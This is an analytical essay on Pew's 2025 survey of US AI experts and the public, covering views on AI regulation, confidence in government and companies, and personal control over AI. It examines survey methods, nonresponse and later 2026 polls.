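# Regulation, trust and personal control in Pew's survey of AI experts and the US public

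## Who was surveyed, and whom do the answers represent?

The Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan American research organization that polls the public on politics, religion, science and technology. Since 2021 it has run a series of surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), on subjects such as driverless cars and the use of algorithms in hiring. On April 3, 2025 it published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which compares the views of US adults with those of people who work on AI. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups' views on governance were much closer. In both groups, more people feared too little regulation than too much, most had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively,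 and most wanted more control over AI in their own lives.

Five people wrote the report: Colleen McClain and Brian Kennedy, senior researchers at Pew Research Center; Jeffrey Gottfried, an associate director; Monica Anderson, who directs internet and technology research; and Giancarlo Pasquini, a research associate. The findings are the respondents' views, not those of the researchers or Pew, which takes no policy positions.

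### The survey of the public

The survey firm SSRS interviewed 5,410 US adults for Pew between August 12 and August 18, 2024, in English or Spanish. Of these, 5,195 responded online and 215 by telephone. All belong to the American Trends Panel, a group of people who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. To find members, Pew draws random home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter with a small payment and asks for the adult whose birthday comes next, so that the household doesn't just choose the person who most likes taking surveys.

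Some kinds of people accept Pew's random invitations more readily than others, and Pew corrects for this by weighting the responses. If a group makes up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each respondent from that group counts roughly double. Pew weights the panel on age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, party, religion, internet use and several other traits, taking most of the targets from the Census Bureau's large household surveys.

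Pew invited 5,961 panel members to this survey, and 91% completed it. They had already agreed to answer surveys, which makes that rate less impressive. McClain and colleagues report that about 11% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, 73% of those it then invited joined the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active in August 2024, and 91% of the active members in the sample responded. Multiplying these four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

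### The survey of AI experts

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts comparable to the Postal Service file, so Pew's researchers had to define an expert and then find people who fit the definition. They defined an AI expert as a US resident whose work or research relates to AI and who was an author or presenter at one of 21 chosen conferences in 2023 or 2024.

The conferences include NeurIPS, a leading research meeting in machine learning, and FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They also include trade events such as the AI and Big Data Expo North America and the AI in Finance Summit New York. Other conferences focus on health care, government or democracy. Pew included the smaller meetings that groups such as Black in AI and Women in ML hold alongside NeurIPS. In Pew's *Q&A* about the study, Kennedy explains that the team worried about hearing from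 too few women and too few Black and Hispanic experts.

This definition includes a scholar of the ethics of hiring software and a doctoral student with a single co-authored paper, but not an engineer who builds AI systems at a company and neither publishes nor gives talks.

The researchers took authors' names from the conference proceedings, which usually included email addresses. If a conference had no proceedings, they used its public list of speakers. They dropped people whose employer or email address suggested they were outside the US, checked doubtful cases on LinkedIn and personal websites, and removed duplicates. That left 8,377 people. They obtained email addresses for 7,933 (94.7%), with help from an email-finding service, and included all 7,933 in the sample.

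Pew sent experts 200 invitations on August 14, 2024, and another 400 the next day, but got very few completed surveys back. It paused until the autumn term had begun, hoping that academics would then be easier to reach, and rewrote the invitation to be more appealing and to stress the importance of the topic. On September 20 it ran a small experiment on 400 people, offering a random half a $25 gift card. Based on the results, it decided to offer the card to everyone. Pew launched the full survey on October 3, sent three reminders, and closed it on October 31, a few days before the presidential election. The expert survey nominally began in the same week as the public one, but most of its answers came in about two months later.

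Two opening questions checked that each person lived in the US and did work or research related to AI. This is what became of the 8,377 names:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 1,013 |
| Refused or broke off | 41 |
| Never logged on | 6,850 |
| No email address found | 444 |
| Screened out as ineligible | 29 |
| Total | 8,377 |

Of the 8,348 people left after excluding the 29 who were ineligible, 1,013 (12%) responded. The great majority of the others never opened the survey, and very few refused outright.

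Most of the experts who answered were men (74%, with 21% women), and most worked at a college or university (66%). Another 21% worked at a private company, 4% at a nonprofit and 2% in government. Half were Asian, 32% were White, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black. Some 40% were under 30 and 40% were students, but 82% had worked on or studied AI for at least five years. Pew's method probably contributed to the high share of academics, because proceedings list every author of every paper while an expo lists only its speakers, and because Pew timed its second attempt to suit the academic calendar.

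Pew can correct a lopsided sample of the public by weighting it to match known population figures, such as the Census Bureau's figure for the share of US adults who are women under 30. It could not do this for the experts, because no comparable count exists for people who work on AI, and there is no fixed definition of who belongs in that group. If 21% of the respondents are women, that might be too few, too many or exactly right. Pew therefore left the expert answers unweighted and says that they represent only the experts who responded. Kennedy answered "No" in the *Q&A* when the interviewer asked whether the results stand for all AI experts.

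The composition of the expert group affects its totals, though not always by much. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI's effect on the country to be positive. If women made up 35% of the group instead of 21%, the total would fall from 56% to about 54%, and with an even split it would fall to about 50%. The total would barely change on questions where the subgroups gave similar answers.

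### What the margins of error cover

Pew reports a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for the public survey and 3.1 for the expert survey. These margins describe how far a random sample's results may differ from the true figure for the whole population by chance alone. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that a margin of 3 points at 95% confidence means that if Pew ran the same survey 100 times, it would expect 95 of the results to be within 3 points of the true figure.

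In a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error is widest for shares near 50%, where it is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*). For the 1,013 experts, this gives the reported 3.1 points. For the 5,410 members of the public, it gives 1.3 points, but Pew's published figure is higher because weighting makes estimates less precise. Subgroups have larger margins. The same formula gives nearly 7 points for the 210 or so experts at private companies, and about the same for the female experts, who are similar in number.

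Both surveys have sampling error, so comparing them requires a combined margin of error. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* calculates this by squaring the two margins, adding them and taking the square root. Here that is √(3.1² + 1.6²) = √12.17, or about 3.5 points. A gap between experts and the public that is wider than this is unlikely to be due to chance. The 39-point gap over AI's effect on the country is far wider, while the 4-point gap in how many worry a great deal about inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts, 66% of the public) only just exceeds it.

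For the experts, however, a 3.5-point margin of sampling error implies too much precision. Such a margin measures the error that comes from drawing names at random, but Pew tried to reach everyone on its list for whom it had an address. The 1,013 respondents chose to answer, and no formula based on sample size can measure the effect of that choice. Printing a margin also conflicts somewhat with saying that the results represent only the respondents, because the margin is meaningful only if one treats them as a random draw from a larger group.

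The larger worry is nonresponse, which biases a result if the invited people who did not answer differ from those who did. Pew Research Center warns in *Understanding error bars in charts* (2025) that published margins understate the true amount of error because they leave out nonresponse bias, and that such errors are usually impossible to calculate.

Economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski think pollsters can at least put limits on them. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, start from an identity that holds for any survey. Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share giving some answer among those who responded, and *q* the share who would have given it among those who did not. Then

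true share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

The survey measures *p* and *r* but not *q*, which in the worst case could be anything from 0 to 100%. Dominitz and Manski apply this worst case to a *New York Times*/Siena election poll with a response rate of 1.4% and get a result for Donald Trump of 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

The same arithmetic applies to Pew's experts. With a 12% response rate and 56% of respondents expecting a positive effect, the share among everyone eligible on the list could lie anywhere between 7% and 95%. Those extremes are implausible because they require all the experts who didn't respond to think alike. Dominitz and Manski take the more useful approach of assuming a limit on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents. If the difference is at most 10 points in either direction, the range is 47% to 65%, or about 9 points each way, nearly three times the published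 margin. The 10-point limit is arbitrary, and readers who think the two groups are more alike can shrink the range in proportion.

We can also use the formula to calculate what the experts who didn't respond would have to believe for a gap to disappear. To erase the 39-point difference over AI's effect on the country, only about 12% of them could expect a positive effect. They would then be more pessimistic than the general public, which is hard to believe of people who chose to work on AI. But the 4-point difference over inaccurate information would disappear if 65% of the nonrespondents were very worried instead of 70%. So the survey is good evidence of large differences between these experts and the public, but weak evidence about small ones in either direction.

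Nonresponse is a problem for the public survey as well as the expert survey. The public survey's cumulative response rate is 3%, and the formula's worst case is even worse for it than for the expert survey. Pew relies on weighting to correct for nonresponse, which works only if the people who answer resemble those who don't within each demographic group. Dominitz and Manski stress that this is an assumption. Pew can partly test it for the public but not for AI experts, because only the public is covered by official statistics. In a 2023 study, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to samples from the American Trends Panel and five other online sources to measure how accurately they estimated figures for the whole adult population.

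### The interviews

Pew also interviewed 30 experts between October 18 and November 26, 2024, a period that spans the election. At the end of the survey, Pew asked for volunteers, and 57% of respondents agreed. Pew chose interviewees from this group, with roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts and of men and women, and a mix of employers. Four professional moderators interviewed experts of their own race or ethnicity in Zoom calls of about half an hour, following a common guide. They asked about AI's impact on society, who designs it, bias in it and how to regulate it. Each interviewee received $100.

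Four Pew researchers sorted the transcripts by theme. Each first coded one transcript alone. They then compared results, adjusted the coding scheme and divided up the remaining transcripts. They chose quotations for the report from the common themes.

The 30 interviewees were deliberately chosen not to match the make-up of the survey. Seven were Black, out of perhaps 20 Black experts in the whole survey, while eight were Asian, out of about 500. Pew had too few Black and Hispanic respondents to report their answers separately, and the interviews were meant to let some of them speak at length. Because the selection is uneven, counting opinions across the 30 would be meaningless. The interviews can show an expert's reasons for a view, or how one person can hold two positions that a multiple-choice question presents as alternatives, but not how common those reasons are. Pew also did not check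 the interviewees' claims, so one interviewee's guess that AI creates maybe 10 jobs for every 1,000 it removes is evidence only of what that expert believes.

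## Do people fear too little regulation of AI or too much?

Pew asked both groups about regulation in the same words. It told people to think about the use of AI in the United States and asked whether they were "more concerned that the U.S. government will" go too far in regulating that use, or not go far enough. They could also answer "not sure". Pew varied the order of the first two answers, so that a habit of picking whatever comes first would not favor either side, and always put "not sure" last. McClain and colleagues give these results:

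| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will go too far | 21% | 28% |
| Will not go far enough | 58% | 56% |
| Not sure | 21% | 16% |

More than half of each group chose "not far enough", and it would still be the majority answer if everyone who was unsure had chosen the other answer. Fewer than 1% of either group skipped the question.

Pew's running text swaps the two "not sure" figures. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the web version of the relevant chapter, gives them as 21% of experts and 16% of the public, and the full report contains the same sentence. The toplines, which are the tables giving each question's exact wording and answers, show 16% of experts and 21% of the public. The toplines are correct, because with the text's figures the experts' answers would sum to 105% and the public's to 95%. The error makes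 the public look more certain than the experts, when the public is less certain both here and on most of Pew's other questions.

Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 64% said the government would not go far enough, compared with 55% of Republicans and Republican leaners. That 9-point gap is larger than the 2-point gap between the experts and the public on the same answer.

### How closely experts and the public agree

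McClain and colleagues describe the two groups as sharing "common ground" on regulation. That is fair for the fear of too little regulation, which 58% of the public and 56% of the experts share, a difference smaller than the combined margin of error of 3.5 points. But the share who fear too much regulation is 7 points higher among experts, which is twice that margin. Excluding people who were unsure, 73% of the public and 67% of the experts fear too little regulation.

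Experts and the public differ much less on this question than on AI in general. Some 47% of experts, but only 11% of the public, are more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. Only 28% of experts mainly fear too much regulation, so some of the excited experts do not. Pew's report does not show how many, but they must make up at least 19% of all experts, the difference between 47% and 28%.

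Nonresponse could undo the expert majority. At the survey's 12% response rate, the majority disappears if *q*, the share of nonrespondents who would have said "not far enough", satisfies

0.12 × 56% + 0.88 × *q* = 50%

which gives a *q* of about 49%. So the people who did not answer would need to differ from those who did by only 7 points. That is quite possible. A researcher who often thinks about AI's effects on society has more reason to open a survey on the subject than a colleague who designs chips, and may also be keener on regulation, though this is a guess.

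The finding that more experts fear too little regulation than too much is much more secure than the finding that a majority fear too little. Among the experts who responded, "not far enough" led "too far" by 28 points. To cancel that lead across the whole list, fear of overreach would have to be about 4 points ahead among the nonrespondents. It seems unlikely that people from the same conferences would differ that much. The 7-point gap between experts and the public in fear of overreach is less secure, because it would disappear if 20% of the nonrespondents feared overreach instead of 28%. The survey is therefore good evidence that more of these conference authors and speakers fear lax regulation than heavy regulation. It can't establish whether a majority fear lax regulation, or whether experts are warier of regulation than the public is.

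The report also doesn't break down the experts' answers to this question by employer or gender, so readers can't tell how much the total depends on the two-thirds of experts who work at universities.

### What the question measures

People who think the current level of regulation is about right, and expect it to stay there, have no answer to Pew's question that fits their view. They can choose whichever seems slightly more likely, too little regulation or too much, or say "not sure". The 21% of the public who were unsure may therefore include people with a clear view as well as people who have never thought about it.

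Pew's question also didn't name a specific policy. A respondent might want a ban on AI-generated impersonations but object to licensing the companies that build AI models, and so worry about both too little regulation and too much. One expert Pew interviewed, who works at a nonprofit, wanted limited regulation so that the country could innovate and compete, but added that "for us not to have guardrails around [AI], to me, is wild." That person could have chosen either of the two main answers or "not sure".

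Pew measured worry about what the government *will* do, so answers reflect both the rules people want and the rules they expect. Two people who want the same rules will answer differently if one expects Congress to do nothing and the other expects it to overreact. A person's answer can also change after an election even if the rules they want stay the same. Because the question is comparative, someone who is terrified of unregulated AI counts the same as someone who is only slightly more worried about too little regulation than too much.

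The forecasts in these answers quickly became outdated. When people responded, in the summer and autumn of 2024, Congress had passed no general law on AI. The main federal measure was an executive order by President Biden requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, more than two months before Pew published its report. Respondents were predicting how the government would act before they knew who would lead it next. Some who feared too much regulation then may fear it less now, without having changed their minds about what good regulation would be.

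### Pew's earlier question about chatbots

In July 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) asked a similar question and found that 67% were more concerned that government would not go far enough, while 31% were more concerned that it would go too far. The 58% in 2024 looks like a fall of 9 points in a year.

The two questions are too different to support that reading. The 2023 question was about chatbots like ChatGPT, while the 2024 question was about AI in general. Pew asked the 2023 question only of the 3,813 respondents, out of 5,057, who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT. That question also had no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to pick a side or skip it, and only 2% skipped it.

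The missing option is enough to reverse the apparent fall. Among people who picked a side, the share who feared too little regulation rose from 68% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. Neither the fall nor the rise is good evidence that opinion changed.

The party gap has the same problem. According to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT*, 75% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans who had heard of ChatGPT feared too little regulation, a gap of 16 points compared with 9 a year later. What the two surveys have in common is a majority in each party worried about laxity. (Early copies of the 2023 article carry a chart wrongly labeled as covering employed adults. Pew corrected the label that October, and the figures did not change.)

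### Polls from 2026

Polls conducted after 2024 cover only the public or registered voters, not AI experts, and they word the question differently from Pew's survey.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked in February–March and again in June–July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results. In June, a Noble Predictive Insights poll for the news service The Center Square, reported by Columbia Gorge News, gave registered voters nearly the same choice. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the shares of people who want more regulation and less. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, so it has an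 interest in the answer.

| Poll in 2026 | Too little, or want more | About right | Too much, or want less | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March | 65% | 26% | 8% | 1% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 68% | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| The Center Square, June | 45% | 23% | 13% | 19% |
| Navigator Research, October | 66% | not given | 12% | 22% |

When pollsters offer "about right" as an answer, roughly a quarter of people choose it. Pew's survey didn't offer it, so these people had to choose another answer. In those polls, the share who object to too much regulation is also well below the 21% of the public who told Pew they feared it. The middle option may explain some of the difference, and so may the tense of the question. Annenberg asked about what the government had already done, and a person can think it has done too little while fearing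 that it will go too far once it acts.

The Annenberg and Center Square polls differ much more in their results than the wording of their questions would suggest. In the same summer, Annenberg found 68% saying "too little" and The Center Square found 45%. Much of the gap comes from people who chose none of the three answers, who were 19% of The Center Square's sample and almost nobody in Annenberg's. Excluding them narrows the gap to 69% against 56%. The Center Square polled registered voters and Annenberg polled adults, which may explain part of the remaining gap. I would not put much weight on any single figure for how many Americans think AI is under-regulated, but in both polls more than three times as many people said "too little" as "too much".

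Wording mattered just as much in 2024. That September, a few weeks after Pew surveyed the public, 72% of Americans told the pollster YouGov that they wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 14 points above Pew's figure for "not far enough". That result appears in a list of polls kept by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulating AI and probably chooses polls that support its case. The same list includes a Center Square poll from April 2025 in which 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. This is consistent with the 45% who said "too little" in June 2026, since people can want regulation and think there is already enough of it.

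Demand for more regulation may be growing. Navigator Research found a six-point increase since December 2025 in the share who want more regulation. Annenberg's evidence is weaker. Its share saying "too little" rose by 2.5 points between the two rounds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.2. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both rounds, and comparing their answers gives a sharper test because it removes the chance differences between two samples. Among them the rise was 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1, which just includes zero.

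Majorities in both parties still want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer round, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, and Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Annenberg's 22-point gap is much wider than Pew's 9-point gap in 2024. One likely reason is that Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, and by 2026 the government was Republican. This can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov found a 17-point gap between supporters of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in September 2024, when a Democrat was president.

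People who use AI a lot are somewhat less likely to want more regulation, but most of them still do. In Annenberg's summer round, 63% of those who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month said "too little", compared with 71% of those who had not used it at all. Navigator Research found 62% among frequent users. Annenberg's frequent users were also less likely than non-users to say "too much" (6% against 13%) and more likely to say "about the right amount" (29% against 15%). Pew's experts, nearly all of whom had used a chatbot, feared too much regulation more often than the public did, but Pew did not offer an "about right" answer.

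A few of these polls partly answer what Pew's question left open. Pew asked only about the U.S. government, but in Annenberg's spring round 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure. Navigator Research gauged how much people care by asking for the top five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share including AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

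An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Many different laws could serve those goals, and respondents can support the goals without accepting any trade-off. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same share, 63%, in Pew's own February 2026 survey, with 19% content with the pace and 2% wanting it faster.

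## Do people trust the government and companies with AI?

People can want the government to regulate AI and still doubt that it would do the job well. Pew asked both groups how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". It also asked how much they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". The order of the two questions was random. McClain and colleagues give the full answers:

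| Confidence | Government: US adults | Government: AI experts | Companies: US adults | Companies: AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Quite a bit | 5% | 11% | 6% | 13% |
| Some | 22% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Not too much | 41% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| None | 21% | 9% | 20% | 16% |
| Not sure | 9% | 3% | 8% | 1% |

Pew's headline figures for low confidence combine the answers "not too much" and "none". By this measure, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts have low confidence in the government. For companies, the figures are 59% and 55%.

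The figures can't show whether people trust the government or companies more, because the two questions measure different things. The government question is about regulating AI effectively, which is mostly a matter of competence, while the company question is about developing it responsibly, which is mostly a matter of conduct. Pew also didn't define "effectively", so someone who wants strict rules and someone who wants hardly any could both have low confidence in the government, for opposite reasons. "U.S. companies" is also broad, covering a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications as well as the firms that build AI models.

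The experts and the public differ more than the totals show. In the public, 21% had no confidence at all in the government, compared with 9% of the experts. Nonresponse is unlikely to explain that gap, because closing it would require about 23% of the experts who did not answer to have no confidence, two and a half times the share among those who did. The public was also more often unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, about 68% of the public and 55% of the experts had low confidence in the government, a gap of 13 points instead of 9.

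The experts were more divided about companies than about the government. More of them had no confidence in companies (16%, compared with 9% for the government), but slightly more also had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies (16%, compared with 13% for the government).

Between 22% and 30% answered "some", the middle of the five levels, which is hard to classify. If it counts as trust, 43% of the experts trusted the government and 43% trusted companies, compared with 29% and 32% of the public. Low confidence would still be more common in all four cases. But the expert majorities are uncertain because only 12% of the experts contacted responded. If just under 50% of the nonrespondents had low confidence in the government, the overall share would fall from 53% to half. The safest conclusion is that few of these experts have much confidence in either the government or companies.

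### Where the experts work

Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had low confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The figures for low confidence in the government were 56% and 48%. The margin of sampling error for comparing the two groups is about 8 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the 21-point gap over companies, but it might explain the 8-point gap over the government. McClain and colleagues describe the two groups' confidence in the government as similar.

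About three times as many university experts as company experts answered the survey, which pushes up the total for low confidence in companies. If *w* is the share of university experts in a group drawn only from these two sectors, then

low confidence in companies = *w* × 60% + (1 − *w*) × 39%

If equal numbers of experts came from universities and companies, 49.5% would lack confidence in companies. That share would be a majority only if university experts made up more than about 52% of the group, and it would fall to 44% if three-quarters worked at companies. So the finding that most experts lack confidence in companies depends on Pew having reached so many academics. The share lacking confidence in the government would change much less, from 52% with equal numbers to 50% with three-quarters from companies.

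The split has several possible explanations, and Pew's survey can't show which are correct. Company employees may know more about their employers' safeguards, or may be reluctant to criticize an industry that pays them. People who distrust AI companies are also less likely to take a job at one.

Pew's interviews with experts give some reasons for the low confidence in government and companies. One university expert said of congressional hearings on AI that "they don't understand it at all", and doubted that Congress could bring in enough specialists to regulate it, but still thought the task was very important. An expert at a private company said that companies have "a ton of responsibility", but thought they gave it too little weight when deciding what to pursue and how quickly to release it. Hiring more technical staff might help Congress understand AI, but it would do little to change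 companies' priorities.

### How the public's answers had changed by 2026

Pew asked 5,119 members of the American Trends Panel both questions between February 17 and 23, 2026, and published the results that June. It used the same wording and answer options as in 2024, so this comparison is much cleaner than the one between Pew's two questions about too little or too much regulation.

Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of US adults with "not too much" or no confidence in the government on AI rose from 62% to 67% between the two surveys. The margin of error for comparing the surveys is about 2.3 points, so the rise is probably real. The share with no confidence at all rose from 21% to 26%, which accounts for the whole increase, while the share with "not too much" stayed at 41%. Low confidence in companies was 59% in both surveys. Chatbot use rose from about a third of adults to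 about half between the surveys, so wider use did not bring more confidence in the industry.

The changes within each party were much larger:

| Low confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| The government | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Companies | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Companies | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to have low confidence in the government, but by 2026 they were 13 points less likely. Low confidence in companies was equally common in both parties in 2024, and by 2026 it was 12 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. The overall share with low confidence in companies stayed at 59% because the fall among Republicans offset the rise among Democrats.

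### Are people judging AI regulation or whoever governs?

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. Republicans became more confident and Democrats less confident, as one would expect if many people based their answers on their opinion of the president.

The same reversal appears in survey questions that have nothing to do with AI. Between May 2024 and September 2025, the share of liberal Democrats who trust the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time fell from 33% to 5%, while the share of conservative Republicans who do rose from 7% to 26%, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology*. The polling firm Gallup found that Republicans' confidence in the executive branch rose by 83 points in a year, although overall trust in government was stable. In *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025),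 from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, 42% of Republicans trusted the federal government, up from 10% a year earlier, and 31% of Democrats did, down from 39%. Trust has long been higher in the party that holds the White House, according to the same report.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of the change on AI comes from the change of president. Suppose that being out of power adds a fixed amount to a party's low confidence, and that the 18 months between the surveys added another fixed amount for everyone. Democrats lost power, so their 20-point rise is the sum of the two amounts. Republicans gained it, so their 9-point fall is the effect of time minus the effect of power:

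time + power = 20

time − power = −9

Solving these equations gives 14.5 points for being out of power and 5.5 points for the passage of time. The model assumes that both parties react equally strongly to losing the presidency, which can't be tested with only two surveys.

Even the 5.5-point change may not be about AI. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that general trust in the federal government fell by about as much in a year, from 22% to 17%.

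But party can't explain most of the low confidence. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government, and in 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans did. Partisan swings can also have causes other than loyalty. Trump revoked Biden's executive order and opposed slowing AI development, which gave Democrats who wanted federal safety rules an AI-specific reason to lose confidence. The shift in confidence in companies is harder to explain by who holds office. Perhaps people came to associate the AI industry with the administration, but Pew did not ask about this.

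### Trust in the United States compared with other countries

Another Pew survey helps to date the reversal. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compared 25 countries and included 3,605 US adults interviewed from March 24 to 30, 2025. In the US, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, so Republicans were already the more trusting party about two months after Trump took office. Apart from the revoked order, people had seen little by then of how the new administration would handle AI. This suggests that much of the reversal was due to which party governed. In most of the other countries, too, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI.

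Overall, 44% of Americans trusted their country on this and 47% did not, which looks far better than the 62% and 67% with low confidence in Pew's other surveys. The wording explains at least part of the difference. This question asked about "trust" in "the United States", alongside China and the European Union, while the others asked about "confidence" in "the U.S. government". Its four possible answers were a lot, some, not too much and none, so "some" was the second-highest, and Poushter and colleagues counted it as trust. Only 8% had a lot of trust, and 37% had some (the figures are rounded). On the five-level confidence scale, 29% answered "some" or higher in 2024 and 25% did in 2026. Together, these results don't show that trust briefly recovered in 2025.

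The 25-country survey used the same wording everywhere, so comparisons between countries are safer. In the median country, 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, with shares ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. The United States ranked 20th, ahead of Japan, Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Greece. Americans were about as likely to trust the European Union (43%) as their own country, and much less likely to trust China (13%). According to the technology news site dev.ua (2026), Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reports another survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country compared.

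### Confidence in the parties

Low confidence in the government seems to be more than dislike of the party in power, because few people who have it seem to trust the opposition more. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job of handling AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party more, as Labow reports. Another 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job. Although Fortune reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, Democrats had gained almost no advantage from it.

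The size of the group that trusts neither party depends on how pollsters ask. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, registered voters chose the Democrats over the Republicans on AI by 51% to 46%, and only 3% gave any other answer (Fox News, 2026). Many of those voters may have had little faith in the party they picked. An NBC News poll of registered voters about a month earlier is closer to AP-NORC's result. The Washington Times (2026) reports that voters in the NBC poll did not trust either party to handle the issues AI will create.

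### Is it inconsistent to want more regulation from a government one distrusts?

In 2024, 58% of the public feared too little regulation and 62% had low confidence in the government to regulate effectively. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the public gave both answers. The same calculation for the experts gives an overlap of at least 9%. The true overlap in each group is probably larger, but Pew's tables do not show it.

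McClain and colleagues interpret the two answers as showing that people worry about too little regulation but are not convinced that the government can provide enough. The answers may be more closely related than that, because the regulation question is about what the government *will* do, and a person who expects it to fall short has little reason for confidence. A science teacher from Utah interviewed for the AP-NORC poll expressed distrust of the government and a wish for more regulation in the same complaint, saying that the government was letting companies do whatever they want and that "we're not going to regulate them".

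That explanation fits the parties in 2026 but not in 2024. If low confidence mainly meant expecting too little regulation, the party with less confidence should also worry more about lax regulation. In 2026, Democrats had less confidence and were more likely to say that the government had done too little. But in 2024, Republicans had less confidence and were less likely than Democrats to fear too little regulation (55% against 64%). Some Republicans probably expected the Biden administration to regulate too much or badly.

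People may also want a regulator they doubt because they think even a weak one is better than none. Without regulation, companies would make the decisions, and people have about as little confidence in companies as in the government.

Others may judge the institution separately from the people running it. In a survey that began on the same day as Pew's in February 2026, 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government to lead AI regulation and only 15% preferred the states, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). Yet 74% of Democrats told Pew that they had low confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. If both surveys represent Democrats accurately, at least three in ten wanted the federal government to lead despite having little confidence in it. This need not be a mistake, since laws usually outlast the administration that passes them.

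The two answers are still in tension for anyone whose low confidence comes from doubts about competence. Badly designed rules can impose costs without making AI safer, and they may favor large companies that can afford lawyers over small ones that can't. An administration can also use its powers over AI for its own ends. A person who expects any of this has a reason to want less regulation, or at least a better regulator first. Some respondents may also never have weighed the two answers against each other. Pew asked about them separately and mentioned no costs, so a general unease about AI could lead someone to pick the more pessimistic answer each time.

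One option is to have independent experts regulate AI. Navigator Research found that people most trust experts outside both government and the AI industry to do this. But those experts could set binding rules for companies only if Congress or the state legislatures gave them the legal power.

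## How much control over AI do people have, and how much do they want?

People who trust neither the government nor companies with AI may still hope to decide for themselves how much of it they live with. Pew asked both groups two questions about this. The first was how much control they think they have "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". McClain and colleagues give these answers:

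| Control people think they have | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 5% | 8% |
| Quite a bit | 9% | 15% |
| Some | 27% | 31% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
| None | 18% | 8% |

59% of the public and 46% of the experts think they have little or no control over AI, while 14% of the public and 23% of the experts think they have a great deal or quite a bit. Pew did not offer a "not sure" option on this question, so people who were unsure had to pick a level or skip it, and only about 1% skipped it.

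The second question was how people feel about the amount of control they have over how AI is used in their lives:

| Feeling about that control | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Would like more | 55% | 57% |
| Comfortable with it | 19% | 38% |
| Not sure | 26% | 4% |

McClain and colleagues stress the first row, where the two groups nearly match. The groups differ widely in the other rows, with experts twice as likely as the public to be comfortable with the control they have, and the public about six times as likely as experts to be unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, 74% of the public (55 ÷ 74) and 60% of the experts (57 ÷ 95) want more control.

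Leaving out people who were unsure means assuming that they would split the same way as everyone else. This assumption matters little here. If Pew had made the unsure members of the public choose, and at least a fifth of them had chosen more control, at least 60% of the public would have said they wanted more control.

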